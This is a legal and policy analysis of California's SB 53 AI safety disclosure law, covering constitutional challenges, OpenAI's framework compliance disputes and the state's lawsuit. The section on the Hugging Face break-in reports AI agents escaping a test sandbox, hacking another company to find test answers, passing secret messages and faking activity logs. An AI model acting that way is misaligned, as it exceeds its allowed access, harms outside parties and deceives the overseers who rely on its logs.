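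Confidential incident reports are easier to defend in one respect, because they mainly describe things that have already happened. Companies routinely have to report accidents to the government, and few judges would want to cast doubt on all those rules. Still, no customer or investor sees the reports, so they don't fit well into the category of commercial speech. If a court applied strict scrutiny, California could cite its interest in stopping an unfolding emergency, which is about as compelling as a state interest can be. That defence works best for the 24-hour reports of imminent danger to life.

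The summaries of risk from internal use are probably the most vulnerable part of SB 53. Like the reports on risks to children in *NetChoice*, they contain a company's assessment of a possible danger and are sent confidentially to the state. California can argue that SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" but doesn't order the developer to carry one out. A court might accept that distinction, though the framework requirement weakens it.

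### The defenders' answers

Supporters of AI disclosure laws want the Ninth Circuit to return to the lenient test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a July filing in the xAI case from a safety group and 28 scholars and organisations, argues that the training-data summaries are commercial speech and that *Zauderer* should apply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief defending the law, in which the institute argued that people need information about AI systems as both consumers and citizens. The institute is devoted to free speech, so its support for the law suggests that concern for the First Amendment doesn't always lead to opposition to compulsory disclosure.

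Defenders of SB 53 can also distinguish the two 2024 cases. The laws in those cases pressed companies to take positions on other people's lawful speech, which raised a danger of censorship. SB 53 deals with weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and models that escape control. Asking a developer how it keeps its model from helping to build a bomb doesn't put much pressure on anyone's political expression. This distinction is convincing in principle, but the acrylamide and glyphosate cases show that the Ninth Circuit has sometimes objected to disclosures even when the dispute was only scientific.

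California would still struggle to satisfy strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, but a challenger could argue that voluntary publication already works well enough. The industry's existing safety policies would then help both sides, because they show that SB 53 imposes only a small burden but also give a court a reason to think the state could have encouraged publication instead of requiring it.

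### The dormant Commerce Clause

The other main constitutional objection is that state disclosure laws interfere with trade between the states. The Constitution gives Congress power over that trade, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden it excessively even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. Under a test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a court can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

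a16z applied this doctrine to state AI laws in September 2025. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. A state law on how developers build models imposes most of its costs outside the state.
2. A developer can't avoid those costs by leaving the state, because customers or other companies may use its model there anyway. This is especially true of open models.
3. It can't confine compliance to one state either, since it has one set of safety practices for the whole country.
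4. Many AI products are free, so the developer can't easily pass the cost on to users.
5. The local benefits are doubtful, because writing protocols and reports doesn't stop anyone from misusing a model.
6. The burden is therefore likely to be excessive.

a16z directed the argument at a California bill on automated decisions, the original version of New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It did not discuss SB 53.

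The obvious reply comes from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very confined conditions, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork that Californians ate. Farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there, and the Court would not strike down a law merely because it disrupted some producers' preferred way of working. It also rejected the idea that large effects in other states automatically invalidate a law.

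The pork case leaves part of the argument open. Six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test, and four of them would have let the farmers' lawsuit continue. a16z also cites a 2025 decision in which another federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota drug-pricing law for controlling sales outside the state. a16z's point about separate operations is correct, because a developer can't publish a safety framework only in California.

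But that matters less for SB 53 than for a conduct rule. Publishing a document online doesn't require a developer to change the product it sells in Texas, unless it chooses to promise something about that product in the document. The dissenting justices in the pork case were worried about a cost increase of 9.2 per cent. For a developer that spends $500 million a year, an equivalent increase would be $46 million, and publishing a framework and filing reports is unlikely to cost nearly that much. Start-ups, a16z's main concern, are mostly exempt from the expensive duties. SB 53 is also hard to call protectionist, since several of the largest developers it regulates are based in California.

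The business groups that challenged the climate laws also made a Commerce Clause argument, as Morrison Foerster notes, but their First Amendment argument was the one that succeeded in November 2026. The same is likely to be true of any challenge to SB 53.

### No known lawsuit against SB 53

No one appears to have challenged SB 53 in court by early December 2026, including the US Justice Department, which had the means to do so. In January the department set up the task force that the executive order had called for, and its memo creating the task force listed interference with interstate commerce among the possible grounds for a lawsuit.

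Its first known target was Colorado, where on 24 April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. The law firm Proskauer described this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order. The department's complaint didn't mention the law's effects on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Officials objected to the law's content. Assistant attorney general Harmeet Dhillon accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That objection doesn't fit SB 53, which has no rules about what a model may say to its users.

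Developers have their own reasons not to sue. Most already publish what SB 53 requires them to publish, so a lawsuit would save them little work and attract bad publicity. Trade associations may prefer to wait for the Ninth Circuit's decision in the xAI case, which could give them a stronger precedent while xAI pays the legal costs. The first serious test of SB 53 may instead come when the attorney general tries to fine a developer, which could then raise the First Amendment in its defence.

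## The first year of SB 53 in force

The attorney general does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 by early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. But events in 2026 tested some of each side's predictions. A watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers in an incident that state officials thought SB 53 didn't cover. Most of the public record concerns OpenAI, so it is better evidence of how the law works in a crisis than of how well the average developer complies.

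### What developers published

Large developers must publish their frameworks on their own websites, but SB 53 doesn't create a public register of who has done so. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

At least two of the largest developers wrote new documents for the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Both companies kept their older safety policies. OpenAI says its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, "remains the foundation" of how it manages serious risks.

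In its new framework, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Loss of control is an addition, since the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess it. But the same four categories appear in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, so OpenAI may have added it to satisfy that code rather than SB 53.

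Keeping two documents appeals to a company's lawyers, who can put cautious promises in the binding one and ambitious ones in the voluntary one. SB 53 limits this tactic a little, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers the voluntary document.

OpenAI also published system cards for its main releases in 2026, as it had done before the law required anything.

No one seems to have scored the new frameworks as thoroughly as Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary ones in 2025. The closest equivalent is a twice-yearly index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict AI rules. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the index found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models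 approached certain danger levels. SB 53 permits this as long as the developer does it openly.

### Two complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made its first allegation in February 2026. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework called for. The model had reached OpenAI's "high" risk level for cybersecurity, at which the framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

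According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It had explained this reading in the safety report it released with the model.

If a developer promises only "appropriate testing", a court would be reluctant to fine it for breaking that promise, because reasonable people could read the words in two ways. But the promise restrains the developer very little if the developer can decide what the words mean on the day it releases the model.

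The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, is stronger because outsiders can check most of it. In its new framework, OpenAI says it will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of the four dangers. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards mentioned the tiers or had a section on any of the four dangers, and the Midas Project counted three violations.

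OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". That defence is weak if the newer document is the one SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow.

If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it broke its framework. If it assigned them but kept the results private, it may have followed the framework, but its transparency reports should still have summarised any assessment of catastrophic risk made under it. OpenAI could argue that the assessments it published cover the same risks, which is reasonably convincing for cyberattacks and weapons but much less so for loss of control.

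Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The state has not said publicly whether it is pursuing them, although the California Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined them to a "sandbox", a part of its network that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. About 700 AI agents, programs that pursue a task with little human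 direction, took part in the attack.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Because nobody was hurt, only SB 53's clause on deception could apply. In July, before more evidence came out, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the break-in arguably failed to meet all of the clause's conditions.

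| Condition | Evidence that the break-in met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | They may simply have been using every available means to pass the test |
| This happened outside a test designed to produce the deception | The test measured hacking ability | OpenAI had deliberately removed the models' safety filters |
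| The deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without instructions to do so | Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion |

SB 53's exclusion for safety tests covers only those designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour, so KQED went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. An independent investigation published in late August, after Snow had spoken, found evidence of faked logs, which makes the first condition easier to meet. The third condition is still a serious obstacle. Snow's reading is defensible, but the question is less clear-cut than it looked in July.

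Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The case for requiring a report would probably have been easier to make under that bill, because it covered a model acting on its own without requiring proof of deception. But it also required an incident to increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

A report to the state might not have contained much anyway. Arnold and Llerena observe that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. They list what officials would need to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings.

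The public has learned some of this, though not through SB 53. The fullest account came from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI allowed to investigate. They could examine only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. After the break-in became public, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local found that SB 53 hadn't covered those incidents either.

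### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names the same two laws as the basis of the case. So California's first big lawsuit over the conduct of frontier AI models appears to rest on laws much older than SB 53.

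Bonta makes two main claims. First, he says OpenAI deceived customers and the public by assuring them that it tested dangerous models in secure conditions under constant monitoring, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had escaped. Second, he says testing such models without adequate safeguards endangered the public, regardless of what OpenAI had said.

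OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The deception claim supports the critics who asked why broken safety promises needed a new statute. Bonta is suing over broken promises under a law California already had, and it gives him remedies SB 53 lacks. He wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, repayment of improperly obtained money and surrender of profits, as well as a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants.

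That penalty is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 of those incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication to the public as a separate violation. If a court found 100,000 such communications, the penalty could reach $250 million for each defendant, though judges may set a lower amount.

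The public nuisance claim should worry free-market critics more than SB 53 does. It is a form of liability after harm, which many of them prefer to rules made in advance. But to decide the claim, a judge would have to say what precautions an AI developer should have taken. California could end up with something like SB 1047's duty of care, created by a court in a single case, without a revenue threshold or a list of factors to consider.

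The investigation also revealed information that OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had made only 27 of its loss-of-control incidents public. Bonta obtained the larger figure of 80, but he says OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. Some of the 80 incidents may have been minor, so SB 53 should not necessarily have caught them all. But the legislature couldn't have learned how many there were from anything SB 53 required OpenAI to publish.

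### What the Office of Emergency Services knows

Incident reports are confidential, so nobody outside the state government can say how many the Office of Emergency Services has received. The office's first annual report is due to the governor and the legislature in January 2027. According to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, the report must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

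Little is publicly known about who reads the filings. Michael Chen, a researcher who worked on AI policy at Oxford, now works at the office, so it has at least some specialist knowledge. Reason's concern that staff would miss important filings among routine ones is still hard to assess, because the size of the staff and the number of filings are unknown.

Chen co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the main study of how California is putting the law into practice, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November 2026. The paper argues that the state's early decisions will shape its management of AI risk for years. California has to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort urgent incident reports from routine ones. The paper also recommends that the state build up independent evaluation of models and make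 sure it hears about enough serious incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face lends strong support to the second recommendation.

The study describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to manage risks while empowering government "to verify industry claims". That description is generous, because SB 53 requires no audit and gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect. In OpenAI's case, outside researchers whom the company had given access and an attorney general with a subpoena did the verifying. The study is also partly an assessment of SB 53 by people who helped to inspire it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, co-led the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball was on the study's advisory group before he joined OpenAI.

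### How the predictions have fared

The prediction of heavy costs has little support so far. No developer seems to have published what it spends on complying with SB 53, and none has said that the law made it stop training frontier models. On 21 August 2026 OpenAI called for the law to go further, which suggests that it does not find SB 53 ruinous. The company had lobbied against the bill in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), though it never appeared on the legislature's list of opponents.

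But OpenAI is one of the richest companies the law covers, so its request is not evidence of the burden on a smaller developer. An expert told Fortune that a stricter law could hinder OpenAI's competitors, and that the request could help OpenAI look responsible after the hack. Andreessen's theory of Bootleggers would predict the first motive. The second is at least as plausible, since *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported the request barely a month after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the hack.

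There is also no public sign that SB 53 has exposed trade secrets. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes xAI's trade-secret lawsuit, but that suit challenges the training-data law rather than SB 53. The fear that foreign spies could copy the confidential summaries is harder to rule out, because they would keep the theft secret.

The critics who expected empty paperwork have a better case. OpenAI's framework promised risk tiers, but none had appeared after three releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 had no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year fits that prediction closely, except that a watchdog group did the work expected of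 whistleblowers.

The paperwork was still of some use. The Midas Project could make its second complaint only because OpenAI had published a specific promise. Without SB 53, OpenAI might not have written that promise, and nobody could have accused it of breaking the law. This is roughly how defenders of disclosure expected it to work, with expert readers in place of ordinary customers, but there has been no known consequence.

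SB 53 has so far produced little public evidence about AI risk, the benefit that mattered most to Reason and the governor's working group. The year's most important facts came from a victim, a voluntary investigation and a subpoena. The state may have learned more from confidential filings, but Bauer-Kahan's remark in August suggests that legislators hadn't seen much of that information.

The hardest of these questions to answer is whether SB 53 deters developers from breaking promises. If the Midas Project is right about the two complaints, they suggest that the law didn't deter OpenAI much. But a developer that runs a routine safety test because its lawyers insist on it won't make the news, so the visible cases will make the law look weaker than it is. A fair test of the law would compare how often developers kept specific promises before and after January 2026, but nobody seems to have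 made that comparison.

### Is disclosure a first step to heavier rules?

Ball, Chilson and Greenhut all feared that a disclosure law would lead to stricter ones. Demands for stricter rules did follow. On 3 September 2026, Wiener, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores and other lawmakers called for frontier companies to slow AI development. By then Illinois had added audits to its version of the law, and the main federal drafts included them too.

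Supporters of SB 53 openly expected more to follow. The bill's findings say that smaller companies may need further legislation, and Newsom, who signed it, said it "does a little, not enough". His spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". People who argue for gathering evidence assume that someone will act on it. The Carnegie study states that SB 53 "should not" be the final chapter of American AI policy.

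All this shows that the people who wanted SB 53 also wanted other laws. The critics' argument needs something more, which is that passing SB 53 made those other laws likelier. There are at least three ways it could have done so:

- The disclosures could reveal dangers that persuade legislators to act.
- The law's definitions, thresholds and reporting system could make a stricter rule easier to write. This is what Ball meant by "an easy hook".
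- The law could fail in public and create a demand for something stronger.

The third fits 2026 best. State officials had to explain to legislators why the country's first AI safety law didn't require a report of the most alarming AI incident so far. Reason had warned that failure might have this effect. The first is less evident, given how little SB 53 has revealed.

The history of the Californian bills suggests the opposite. SB 53 followed the veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047, and became weaker before it passed, which Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes to industry lobbying. New York softened its law to match. In both states, disclosure replaced a stricter rule that legislators had already approved. Supporters had also proposed audits before the disclosure rules took effect, in SB 1047 and in the July 2025 draft of SB 53.

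The incidents of 2026 might have led to the same demands without SB 53. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California who opposed SB 1047 and doesn't regret it, responded to the break-in by repeating his call for a federal institute to regulate how companies train models. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown. California's filing requirement probably had little to do with either.

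But the break-in can't explain all of the stricter proposals, because some came before it. The federal draft of June 2026 already required outside verification, and its sponsors credited Illinois's bill. Officials' alarm in April over Anthropic's Mythos model may have contributed to the draft, and so may the example of the state laws.

Better evidence could separate the two explanations.

| What to compare | Result if disclosure laws lead to heavier rules | Result if incidents do |
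|---|---|---|
| Similar states with and without a disclosure law | Those with one adopt audits or conduct rules sooner | Both groups act at about the same time |
| The reasons sponsors give for new bills | Filings under SB 53, or gaps in it | News of accidents and attacks |
| Legislators who rejected SB 1047 but voted for SB 53 | They move towards stricter rules faster than similar legislators in states without such a law | They move at the same speed |

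Comparing states would be the most informative, but also the easiest to get wrong. California, New York and Illinois passed disclosure laws partly because their legislators already wanted to regulate AI, so these states would probably adopt stricter rules sooner even without those laws. The best comparison would be with states that nearly passed a disclosure law but failed for an unrelated reason. Utah comes close, because its bill died after the White House objected, but the White House might well object to a stricter Utah bill too.

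The sponsors' reasons will be easier to study. Seven Assembly Democrats who withheld their votes on SB 1047 voted for SB 53, and some of them may soon have to vote on amendments to it. If they support audits because of something in the Office of Emergency Services' first annual report, critics will have their first good example of disclosure itself leading to regulation. The report may contain too little to persuade them, since the office has already decided that the year's best-known incident didn't count.
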